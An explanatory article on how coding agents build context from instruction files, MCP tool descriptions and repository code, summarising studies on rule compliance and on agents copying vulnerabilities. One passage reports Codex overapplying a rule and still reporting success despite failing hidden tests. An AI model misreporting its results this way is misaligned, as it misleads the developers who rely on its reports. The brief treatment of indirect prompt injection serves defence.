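# How tool descriptions and repository files shape the code a coding agent writes

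## What does a coding agent read before it writes code?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools to read, write and run code in a repository, the folder of source files and recorded changes that makes up a software project. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs the tests and returns a patch, a set of changes for the developer to accept or reject. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are names for the harness, the program that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text, and the harness carries out every operation on the files.

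The developer's request is usually a small part of the model's input. The harness also loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which give project guidance in natural language. The agent reads existing code and documents as it works, and outside services may offer it tools, each with a free-text description. The request and this material make up the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. Much of the context comes from people other than the developer, possibly including strangers to the project or an attacker. How each kind of input affects the correctness and security of the code depends first of all on how it enters the context.

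### One request, from prompt to patch

Suppose a company runs an invoicing web service, and a developer asks a coding agent to add an export endpoint, which is an address where a logged-in customer can download their invoices as a spreadsheet.

Before the model receives that sentence, the harness builds a much longer text around it. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first prompt in Codex has three parts: the instructions, a system message with general rules such as coding standards; the tools that the agent can call; and the input, a list of text, images and files that includes AGENTS.md and details of the local environment. ByteByteGo's technical explainer, *How OpenAI Codex Works*, divides the prompt into more layers, with the developer's message at the bottom. Above it are the working directory and shell, the contents of any AGENTS.md files, the permission rules of the sandbox (the restricted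 environment in which commands run), developer instructions from configuration files, instructions specific to the model, the tool definitions and the system message.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that then begins. The harness sends the prompt to the model and the model generates a response, a step called inference. If the response includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and the model continues with the result in its context.

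In one possible run for the export endpoint, the model asks for a search on the word "invoice", and the harness appends a list of matching files to the context. The model asks to read the file that defines the invoice table, and then an older file with an endpoint for downloading monthly reports. It writes a new function, has the harness run the tests, gets back a failure message, corrects a column name and tries again. Once the tests pass, it stops calling tools and writes a short closing message. By then the context holds the original sentence plus perhaps several thousand lines of code, file listings and test output, in the order they arrived.

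Retrieved context is the repository code or documents that a retrieval method selects or that the agent finds by searching. Nobody reviews the selection before the model uses it. If the company keeps its permission check (the code that confirms that a customer owns the invoices they ask for) in a file that the searches miss, the model writes the endpoint without the check in its context. And if the monthly-report endpoint is older than the check, the context includes a working example that lacks one.

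### Tools from outside the harness

The harness comes with tools for reading files and running commands. Other tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The MCP specification's overview names three parties: the host, which is the AI application (here, the harness); the server, which provides context and tools; and the client, a connector inside the host. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026 (release announcement, Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the maintainers are aiming to release the next one on 30 March 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Model Context Protocol, 2026).

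Suppose the invoice company connects its agent to a server that answers queries about the production database. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, according to the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026). The server returns a definition of each tool, with a unique name, a tool description (free text on what the tool does) and an input schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes). The definition can also include a display title, an output schema and annotations. The specification's example is a tool called `get_weather`, whose description is "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema has one required argument, the location, which has its own short free-text description.

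The harness places these definitions in the context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. Clients should also pass on execution errors so that the model can adjust its arguments and retry. Whoever runs the server supplies the descriptions, results and error messages.

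The protocol's designers intend this text to guide the model. They describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's prompt. They also advise developers whose tools create temporary objects to state the expiry time in the description, so that the model can take it into account. A server may change its list of tools over time, and should then notify any client that has subscribed to such changes. A developer who reviewed the tools at installation may therefore not have seen the list the agent uses a month later.

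The specification makes two statements about how far a client should trust what a server writes about its own tools, and they differ in scope. The firmer one, in the section on tools, requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Annotations consist of a title and four yes-or-no hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether it can destroy data, according to a March post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The free-text description is a separate field, which the requirement does not mention. The broader statement appears in the overview, both in the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the draft that preceded the July release. It extends the untrusted category to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", again with an exception for trusted servers.

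On a natural reading, the broader wording also covers the free-text description, but it is much less clear what a client should do about it. Distrusting an annotation means that the harness does not skip a confirmation prompt just because a server has labelled its tool read-only. But the model has to see a tool's description to use the tool at all, and neither passage explains how a client should decide which servers to trust. The overview states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This is a sensible safeguard against harmful calls, but it does not address the description, which is already in the context alongside the code the model is writing before any call is proposed.

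### How instruction files reach the model

Codex looks for instruction files starting at the project root, which by default is the directory that contains Git's own records, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex then checks each directory down to the one the developer is working in, takes at most one file from each, and joins the files with blank lines. It stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Because Codex starts at the root, a large general file can use up the limit before Codex reaches the more specific files below. A developer can also keep a personal file that applies everywhere, which OpenAI's *Customization* suggests using for preferences such as review style and verbosity.

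Claude Code does much the same with files called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, at the start of a session it loads every such file in the working directory and the directories above it, in order from the top of the file system down. It loads one from a subdirectory only when the model first works with a file there. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above. So if a repository contains both files, Codex and Claude Code get different instructions. Even a private, uncommitted CLAUDE.local.md stops Claude Code from loading the AGENTS.md that the rest of the team relies on, unless the developer changes the setting.

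When files conflict, OpenAI writes that those closer to the working directory override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Anthropic writes that files do not override one another, and that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. In both products, the harness joins the files end to end and the earlier rule stays in the text, so any precedence depends on how the model responds to position.

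Anthropic says Claude treats a CLAUDE.md file as "context, not enforced configuration". The harness delivers the file's contents as a user message after the system prompt, and Claude may not follow them strictly, especially if they are vague or conflicting. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. For rules that must hold whatever the model decides, it recommends permission settings and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before a tool call. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026), a guide for Codex users, also distinguishes a configuration file with hard runtime controls from an AGENTS.md file in natural language. But it reports that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer, whatever the configuration.

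Instruction files can also outlast instructions given in chat. When a Claude Code session grows long, the harness can compress the earlier conversation and may lose instructions that the developer gave only in chat. It keeps the project's main CLAUDE.md in context by rereading the file from disk and inserting it again.

### What developers write in them

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) give the largest description of these files in *Agent READMEs*. They started with 8,370 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub that had contributions from coding agents and at least five stars. Stars are users' bookmarks, and a rough sign that a project is more than a toy. In the root directories they found 2,303 instruction files across 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The median length ranged from about 335 words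 for Codex files to 535 for Copilot files.

Two inspectors labelled the contents of 332 randomly sampled files by hand, and a third settled disagreements. A file could have several labels.

| Kind of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Test procedures | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
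| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

The security figure corresponds to about 49 files. It counts any security guidance, so a single line about passwords would get the same label as a full account of who may access what. A project with no security guidance in its file may still have security rules in its automated checks or review process. But in roughly 85% of the sampled projects, the one document that the harness is sure to load at the start gives no security guidance, so the model has to rely on its training, the request or whatever it finds in the code.

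The files also tend to grow. Depending on the product, between 59% and 67% of them have changed in more than one commit (a recorded set of changes). A typical update to a Claude Code file adds 57 words, while median deletions stay below 15 words for all three products. Developers seem to add rules as new needs arise and to seldom remove them. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether such files improve the resulting code.

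### One text with many authors

When the model writes the export endpoint, everything described so far is in a single sequence of text. According to ByteByteGo, each layer of a Codex prompt has a role (system, developer or user) that indicates its priority to the model. But the role shows which slot the harness put the text in, not who wrote it. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, even if a former colleague wrote the file and the user has never opened it. A tool result may contain a function from the company's lead engineer or one that an outside contributor sent in last week, and the two look alike.

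The model lacks provenance here, meaning a record of where a piece of context came from and who could change it. Much of this information exists; Git, for example, stores the author of every committed line, but the agent sees it only if it looks it up. The optional annotations on MCP content cover its intended audience, priority and time of modification, but not its author. The harness sometimes uses provenance before loading a file. When a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working directory, Claude Code first asks the user for approval, which Anthropic explains as protection against files that other people commit to a shared project. Once the user agrees, the imported text is added to the rest of the context. Indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user or developer places instructions in material that the model reads, exploits this lack of provenance.

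A piece of context can affect the code in three ways. The model can learn a fact from it, as when the table definition shows that the service stores amounts in cents, so the model makes the export function divide by 100. The model can also imitate it. The monthly-report endpoint already produces a downloadable file, so the model copies its structure, helper functions and error handling into the new function, and may also leave out a permission check, as the endpoint does. Or the model can obey it, as when AGENTS.md contains an instruction to run the tests before committing and the agent runs them.

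The facts, examples and instructions an agent reads can go wrong in different ways. A fact can be out of date, an example can contain a flaw that nobody has described, and an instruction can come from someone with no authority to give it. One input may also combine these. For example, a tool description can include a fact about what the tool returns, a sample call, and an instruction to always use the tool before writing a query.

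In real projects, it is hard to tell whether an agent is obeying a rule or imitating the existing code. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied two repositories whose instruction files had gained a rule to indent code by four spaces, and compared the share of agent-written lines that broke it before and after. The share fell from 60.8% (208 of 342) to 11.0% (939 of 8,516) in the Claude Code repository, and from 20.2% to 7.6% in the Copilot repository. Some of the drop is probably obedience, but an agent that merely copies the surrounding style will also follow the rule more often as more of the codebase does, and the model behind the agent may have changed in the meantime. The researchers say that two cases cannot establish causality. Security rules are also seldom as simple as indentation, which is about the easiest rule to follow and check.

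### How to score the security of a patch

To measure how an input affects security, researchers need a definition of failure that a machine can check. They usually classify failures using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, called CWE classes. One class is SQL injection, in which a user's input ends up running as a database command. The export endpoint is at risk of another, Missing Authorization (CWE-862), in which a program performs an action without checking that the person requesting it has permission.

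Suppose an agent writes the endpoint ten times, starting fresh each time. A functional test logs in as customer A, requests A's invoices and compares the returned file with the expected contents. Eight of the ten versions pass. A second test, also logged in as customer A, requests customer B's invoices. This test is a proof-of-concept exploit, a prepared input that shows a particular vulnerability is present by triggering it. Five of the eight versions that passed the functional test return B's invoices, which makes them "correct but exploitable".

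That leaves three versions out of ten that work and withstand the attack, so the secure pass rate is 30%, compared with an ordinary pass rate of 80%. Dividing by the eight working versions instead would give 37.5%, so two studies with identical results can report different figures. The secure pass rate is better than a count of vulnerabilities alone, because an agent could score perfectly on that count by writing an endpoint that returns nothing. But it only covers the attacks in the test suite. A version that protects B's invoices may still be open to SQL injection, and a suite that doesn't test for SQL injection would count it as secure.

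## Do instruction files improve the code?

Companies that make coding agents encourage developers to write instruction files, and many harnesses have a command that has the agent draft one. Researchers can test whether these files help by giving an agent the same task with and without one, then running the same tests on both patches. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which reports probably the most thorough experiment of this kind, found that the files had no reliable effect on whether the code passed its tests and clearly raised costs.

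### The ETH Zurich experiment

The researchers used two benchmarks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects. An agent solves a task if its patch passes tests the agent has not seen. None of those projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers built a second benchmark, CTXbench, from 12 lesser-known Python repositories that had such files. They started from 5,694 pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) and kept 138 tasks.

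Many of the pull requests had poor descriptions and no tests, so the researchers had Codex, running GPT-5.2, write a detailed description of each task and new tests for it. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

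Four pairs of harness and model attempted each task once per condition. In one condition there was no instruction file. In another, the pair's own model had written the file with the harness's recommended command. On CTXbench there was also a condition with the developers' file, which averaged 641 words. The success rates on CTXbench were:

| Harness and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
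|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Model-written files lowered average success by 2 points on CTXbench (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect, so neither result is good evidence of harm. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), or 13 extra successes in 552 runs. The Qwen model, the weakest of the four, solved 11 more tasks with the file, while Claude Code solved four fewer.

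Developer-written files led to a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than model-written ones (p = 0.038), which the paper's introduction reports as a relative gap of 7%. This was the only one of the four comparisons of success with a p-value below 0.05, and a Bonferroni correction for the four tests would raise it to about 0.15. Neither kind of file differed reliably from having no file at all. Each success rate in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit or harm of a few points.

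The cost results are much firmer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXbench (p < 0.001). Developer-written files also raised it (p = 0.013). With them, the average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Code and from $0.38 to $0.54 for Codex with GPT-5.2.

### Why obedience can cost money and change nothing

Records of the agents' tool calls show that the instruction files changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used tools specific to the repository 2.5 times per task when the file named them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. With an instruction file in the context, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

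The extra exploration didn't lead agents to the relevant files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file changed by the developers' fix, and instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number on either benchmark. Yet 8 of the 12 developer-written instruction files contained an overview of the codebase, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models wrote. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it spent steps looking for the file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

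Suppose the invoice company's AGENTS.md has an instruction to run the whole test suite before finishing. The harness adds the test output to the context, and the model processes it again at every later step. If the export endpoint was already right, the run only confirms that. If the developer wanted the dates in another format and no existing test covers dates, the suite passes and the patch is still wrong. In both cases the company has paid more for the same patch. An extra test run improves the patch only when an existing test catches a mistake the agent would otherwise have missed and can then fix.

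In a follow-up, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the model-written files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing section cut the average cost from 47 to 37 cents on CTXbench (p = 0.023) and from 33 to 28 cents on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.0035). Success fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on one benchmark and rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on the other, but neither change was significant. The testing instructions therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 20% of the cost without measurably improving success.

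The overviews may have failed because the repositories already had documentation. When the team deleted all other documentation and example code, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The team left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. Many smaller projects have little other documentation, which may be why some developers report better results after adding a file.

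But adding more to the file doesn't reliably help, even when the agent has nothing else to work from. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote instruction files for five small Python libraries, covering every combination of five kinds of content, and then had to rebuild each library from the file alone. Files with all five kinds of content were not reliably better than shorter combinations. About 13% of the GPT-5.4 versions passed all the original tests, and none of those by Gemma 4, a smaller open model, did. Polandra and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding a library from scratch is an odd task. The experiment also had no condition without a file.

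The detailed task descriptions in CTXbench may also have left the instruction files with less to add. When the ETH team rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way, success rose by about 15 points. A developer who types a single sentence, as in the export example, leaves out more of what the agent needs to know, and an instruction file might supply some of it.

### From "reduce" to "no significant effect"

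The study's best-known conclusion has since been revised. The first version appeared in February 2026. Its abstract, which is on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR under the title *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, concluded that instruction files "tend to reduce task success rates" because unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The current version concludes that the files do not generally improve success and reports no significant effect in either direction.

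Months later, *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (June 2026) still repeated the earlier claim, citing the ETH study as finding that model-written files "reduce" success. Anyone who advises against instruction files on the grounds that they make code worse is relying on a result the ETH researchers no longer claim. They now recommend leaving out model-written files for the time being, and limiting human-written ones to what an agent needs and the README doesn't already contain, such as unusual conventions.

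The models are also dated. The successors to Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might need an overview even less, or make better use of a rule.

### A smaller test with newer models

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on real pull requests from three Python repositories. The agent got either no instruction file, the full text of AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a folder of topic files to consult when it chose. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three runs of each task in each condition. For two of the repositories, the folder held roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as AGENTS.md, so the folder condition changed the content of the instructions as well as how the agent received them.

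Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% in each of the other conditions. Codex passed 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the folder. None of these differences was significant.

On its own this is weak evidence, because the study could easily have missed a large effect. Most tasks either passed every time or failed every time, so there were few where a file could change the result. Khatri puts the effect at under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex, but says these bounds describe the data and are not a properly powered test. In Khatri's simulations, a study with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The study is also not a fully independent check on the ETH result, since at least one repository, a compiler called opshin, appears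 in both.

Khatri's account of how the agents failed is more informative than the averages. In one task the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a rejection. In another the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug into it. Khatri concludes that agents fail such tasks because they lack implementation skill, and that a file of project conventions doesn't help with this. To check, Khatri reran two near misses in all three conditions with both agents, and AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass.

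This explanation is plausible for those tasks, but it depends on one person's reading of a handful of failures. It also doesn't rule out that a file could help by stating a fact the agent cannot infer from the code, and Khatri did not test files written for a particular task.

### Running time

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex with the model gpt-5.2-codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file cut the median running time from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, a drop of 28.6%. It also cut the median number of output tokens, the fragments of text the model generates, by 16.6%.

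They did not measure whether the code was correct, so a faster run could still have produced a worse patch. They compared 50 of the outputs with the developers' own changes, but only to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt.

Lulla and colleagues measured efficiency, so their study and the ETH one can disagree only about cost, although some papers, including *Probe-and-Refine*, present the two as reaching opposite conclusions about whether the files help. Part of the disagreement about cost comes from what each team counted. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total number of tokens rose by 1.3%, because an agent reads far more text than it writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that input tokens drive the cost of agentic coding and that using more tokens does not lead to higher success.

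The findings still conflict. The ETH team found that developer-written files made agents take more steps and made GPT-5.2 use 20% more reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Lulla and colleagues suspect that a file saves time by reducing how much the agent has to search, but the ETH agents searched more when given one. The difference may arise because Lulla and colleagues accepted only pull requests with at most 100 changed lines, and only instruction files that described the project, its architecture and its conventions.

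The wording of a file may matter more than its presence. The testing sections in the ETH files led to extra test runs and raised the cost, but a warning in the opshin compiler's AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes seems to have prevented some. In Khatri's runs, Claude Code started the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average duration fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Codex showed no such saving, and Khatri noticed the effect only after the fact, on five tasks at most. The effect is plausible, though, because without a warning an agent can discover that a test suite is slow only by waiting for it.

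### Which rules do agents follow?

The uv result suggests that agents are very obedient, but it is an easier test than a rule that contributes nothing to the task. An agent has to install packages somehow, and a file that names uv only determines which tool it uses.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule by adding it to the end of the instruction files for 86 CTXbench tasks. The rule required a short marker comment in every Python function that the agent added or changed. It had four versions: a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify...") and a prohibition. A run counted as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

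| Harness and model | Direct | With reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even the best combination broke the rule in more than a fifth of runs. Sonnet 5 obeyed the direct wording about four times as often as the prohibition, although both demand the same thing. In all three combinations where wording made a significant difference, the conditional wording was obeyed less often than the direct wording or the wording that gave a reason. The researchers tried only one sentence per style, so these differences may come from the specific sentences rather than the styles. They also ran the two open models only in Qwen Code, so those models' very low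 compliance rates could come from the models, the harness or the pairing.

Tsuchida and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by McMillan, in which neither the file's length nor the rule's position changed compliance. That result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that longer files reduce adherence.

Agents also follow developers' own rules unevenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, turned instructions from 621 versions of real instruction files into scripts that check a commit, and ran them on 6,541 commits by agents. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never. The average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to how often they follow any particular rule. As with the indentation rules, commits can't show whether an agent obeyed an instruction or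 copied code that already conformed.

Rules that tell an agent to refuse work seem especially weak. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested four agents on the policies that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. No agent refused unaided when a policy required it to. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, but this doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers quoted the prohibition in the prompt, three agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time. Requests to disclose the use of AI worked much better, and compliance reached 77% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 when the prompt quoted the rule.

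An agent can also apply a rule too widely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked with the same rules file. One line in it concerned idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. Codex applied the line to parts of the program the task had not named. Its pass rate on the hidden tests fell by a third, but it still reported success. The pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode changed by less than 2.5 points.

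It is debatable whether Codex was wrong, because the company that wrote the rule might have wanted it applied everywhere, and the hidden tests covered only what the task specified. The ETH results have the same limitation, which in their case can hide benefits. An agent that uses the team's package manager and follows its conventions gets no credit for doing so if the tests would have passed anyway. A flat success rate therefore doesn't show that instruction files are useless, and it is consistent with the ETH team's view that they are good for specifying unusual practices.

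### Other languages, and security

The studies by Gloaguen, Khatri and Polandra and their colleagues all measured correctness on Python code. Models are trained on a great deal of Python and may already be able to use its usual tools without instructions, so a file could help more in a less common language. The files are also more common in some other languages. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 40.8% of the TypeScript projects and 24.3% of the Python ones.

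The closest evidence from other languages comes from *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which covers nine languages and tests whether agents benefit from material saved from earlier, related tasks. The material helped only when it was compact and correctly selected, and badly chosen material sometimes hurt performance. This is consistent with the ETH team's advice to keep instruction files minimal, but the benchmark did not test instruction files themselves.

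None of these success rates measures security, which Gloaguen and colleagues leave to future work. The hidden tests check only whether the code works, so a patch that works but is exploitable passes them. An instruction file could leave the pass rate unchanged while greatly raising or lowering the share of patches that are both correct and secure. Telling the agent to run more tests won't expose a missing permission check unless a test for it already exists.

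## Do agents copy weaknesses from existing code?

An agent reads a project's existing code whether or not the project has an instruction file. In the invoicing example, the agent modelled the new endpoint on an older one that lacked a permission check. That check is a safeguard, meaning code that enforces a security rule the new code also needs. The older endpoint is an insecure exemplar, meaning code that does a similar job to the new code without the safeguard and that an attacker can exploit in the same way.

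Developers usually want new code to resemble the old, so an agent that imitates existing code causes harm only if it also copies the flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether agents do this. In both, every agent produced secure code less often when similar code in the repository was insecure. The drop ranged from a few percentage points to almost 50, depending mainly on the kind of task.

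### The same task in different surroundings

The researchers kept the task, the prompt and the security tests fixed and changed only the related code, which is existing code that does something similar to what the agent has to write. Each repository had one version with secure related code and another with insecure related code. Where an agent could do the task without related code, there was also a version with none. A consistent difference in the results must therefore come from the related code.

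They scored each condition by its secure pass rate. For surroundings C, in slightly simplified notation:

secure pass rate(C) = E[ pass(y) × ∏ᵥ secᵥ(y) ]

Here y is one attempt by the agent. The term pass(y) is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. For each CWE class v that the task could plausibly have, secᵥ(y) is 1 if the tests find no weakness of that class and 0 if they find one. The symbol ∏ means these terms are multiplied together, and E is the average over all tasks and attempts. One zero makes the product zero, so an application that works and resists SQL injection but stores passwords in plain text scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

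### Web applications next to other web applications

The first experiment used web backends, the server side of web applications. The researchers took 24 small applications from a benchmark called AutoBaxBench, such as a template manager and a bid tracker for silent auctions, and requested each one in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, for a total of 96 tasks. The tests covered seven CWE classes, including SQL injection and path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder. Each of three agents attempted every task three times per condition: Claude Code with Opus 5, Claude Code with GLM 5.3 (a model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

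The repository held up to five finished applications next to the folder for the new one. They could have at least one of the same classes of weakness as the new application, but the new application didn't depend on them and the default prompt didn't mention them. Each finished application had a secure and an insecure version, and both passed their functional tests.

Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the secure pass rate by an average of 3.4 points, with drops ranging from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, with gains ranging from 1.4 points for GLM 5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

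These effects are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so Opus 5's drop amounts to about six attempts and GLM 5.3's to 13. All six comparisons went in the expected direction, which is stronger evidence, although each agent's two comparisons share a baseline and so aren't independent. Comparing secure with insecure neighbours directly avoids that problem and gives a gap of 7.8 points on average and 12.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the existing style, going from one neighbour to five also increased both the harm and the benefit for all three agents. The effect is therefore probably real, but modest when the applications are unrelated.

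Insecure code nearby didn't seem to lower agents' standards in general. The researchers tested this with neighbouring code whose possible weaknesses didn't overlap with those of the task, and told agents to follow the existing style, which should have made any effect easier to see. Results differed little between secure and insecure neighbouring code, and the small differences went in different directions for different agents.

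A finer test, in which the neighbouring code contained only one class of weakness, gave a consistent result. Weaknesses of that class became more common in the new code, especially poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs code supplied by another user). Other classes changed little. Agents therefore seem to copy particular patterns that fit the task, and a badly written payment module poses little threat to a new search page unless both face the same kind of attack.

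### Missing functions in real projects

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and focused on memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of reserved memory, which can crash a program or, at worst, let an attacker take control. The researchers began with 1,507 recorded vulnerabilities from a benchmark called CyberGym, each with the developers' fix and a proof-of-concept exploit. In 804 of these, the fix changed a single function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20, from five projects including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript.

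For each one, they cut out the code that the fix had touched and asked the agent to write the missing part from a short description that did not mention the weakness. They then edited the similar code elsewhere in the project by hand to create a secure and an insecure version of it. To make sure the edits hadn't interfered with the test, they confirmed that in both versions the exploit still worked on the old code and failed on the fixed code.

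All five agents (the original three, plus Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra) succeeded more often when the surrounding code was secure than when it was insecure. The gap in success rate ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap. It made five attempts at each of the 20 tasks in each condition, and succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts with secure surrounding code and 42 of 100 with insecure code.

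One pair of its runs shows how this happens. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, the agent had to finish a function that appends a two-byte identifier to a file path. The path is stored in a fixed-size array, so the function needs to check that there is room for two more bytes. In both runs, the agent searched the project and found a function that does the same job for another type of card. When the surrounding code was secure, that function had the length check, and the agent wrote that it was "applying that block verbatim". The resulting code survived the exploit. When the surrounding code was insecure, that function lacked the check, the agent again followed it almost line by line, and the program crashed.

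As far as the visible record shows, the agent copied existing code in both runs, and the first patch was secure because the code it copied was secure. The secure run is therefore weak evidence that the agent takes care over security, although most of the model's reasoning is hidden and it may have considered more than it wrote. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish between taking care and copying good code, so a large part of an agent's 91% score in a well-kept repository may come from the quality of the existing code.

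### Why the two results are so far apart

The 3.4-point figure compares insecure neighbours with none, while the 35.4-point figure compares insecure surroundings with secure ones. The like-for-like comparison is 7.8 points against 35.4, which is still a large difference.

Sun and colleagues attribute it to how much the agent needs the existing code. An agent can write a template manager from its specification without opening any other application, but it can't complete a function inside FFmpeg without learning how the surrounding code works.

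The choice of tasks probably matters as well. The researchers picked C/C++ tasks that each had a known weakness and a close match elsewhere in the project. Often the missing part is a short block whose security depends on one check, so copying the wrong block is enough to fail the task. A backend has many more parts and must resist attacks for every weakness class that applies to it. If it already fails because of weak password storage, copying an SQL injection flaw can't lower its score further. Both reasons suggest that 35 points is closer to the effect in an unfavourable case, where a security-critical gap can be filled from a near-identical example, than to the effect on an average change.

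Twenty pairs from five projects are also a small sample for a general estimate. The 100 attempts per condition repeat the same 20 tasks, so they provide much less independent information than 100 different tasks would. There is no condition without related code, because the agent can't do the tasks without the project, so there is no way to tell how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 49-point gap comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping.

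The functional check in this experiment is weak. The researchers counted a patch as working if the project built, because their descriptions don't specify every detail of the missing code. A patch that builds and doesn't crash on the exploit counts as a success even if it does the job badly or returns an error for every input. This probably can't explain a gap of 35 points, because the same check applied in both surroundings, but it could overstate the benefit of any prompt that makes agents write more defensive code. The backend results don't have this problem, because those applications had to pass functional tests.

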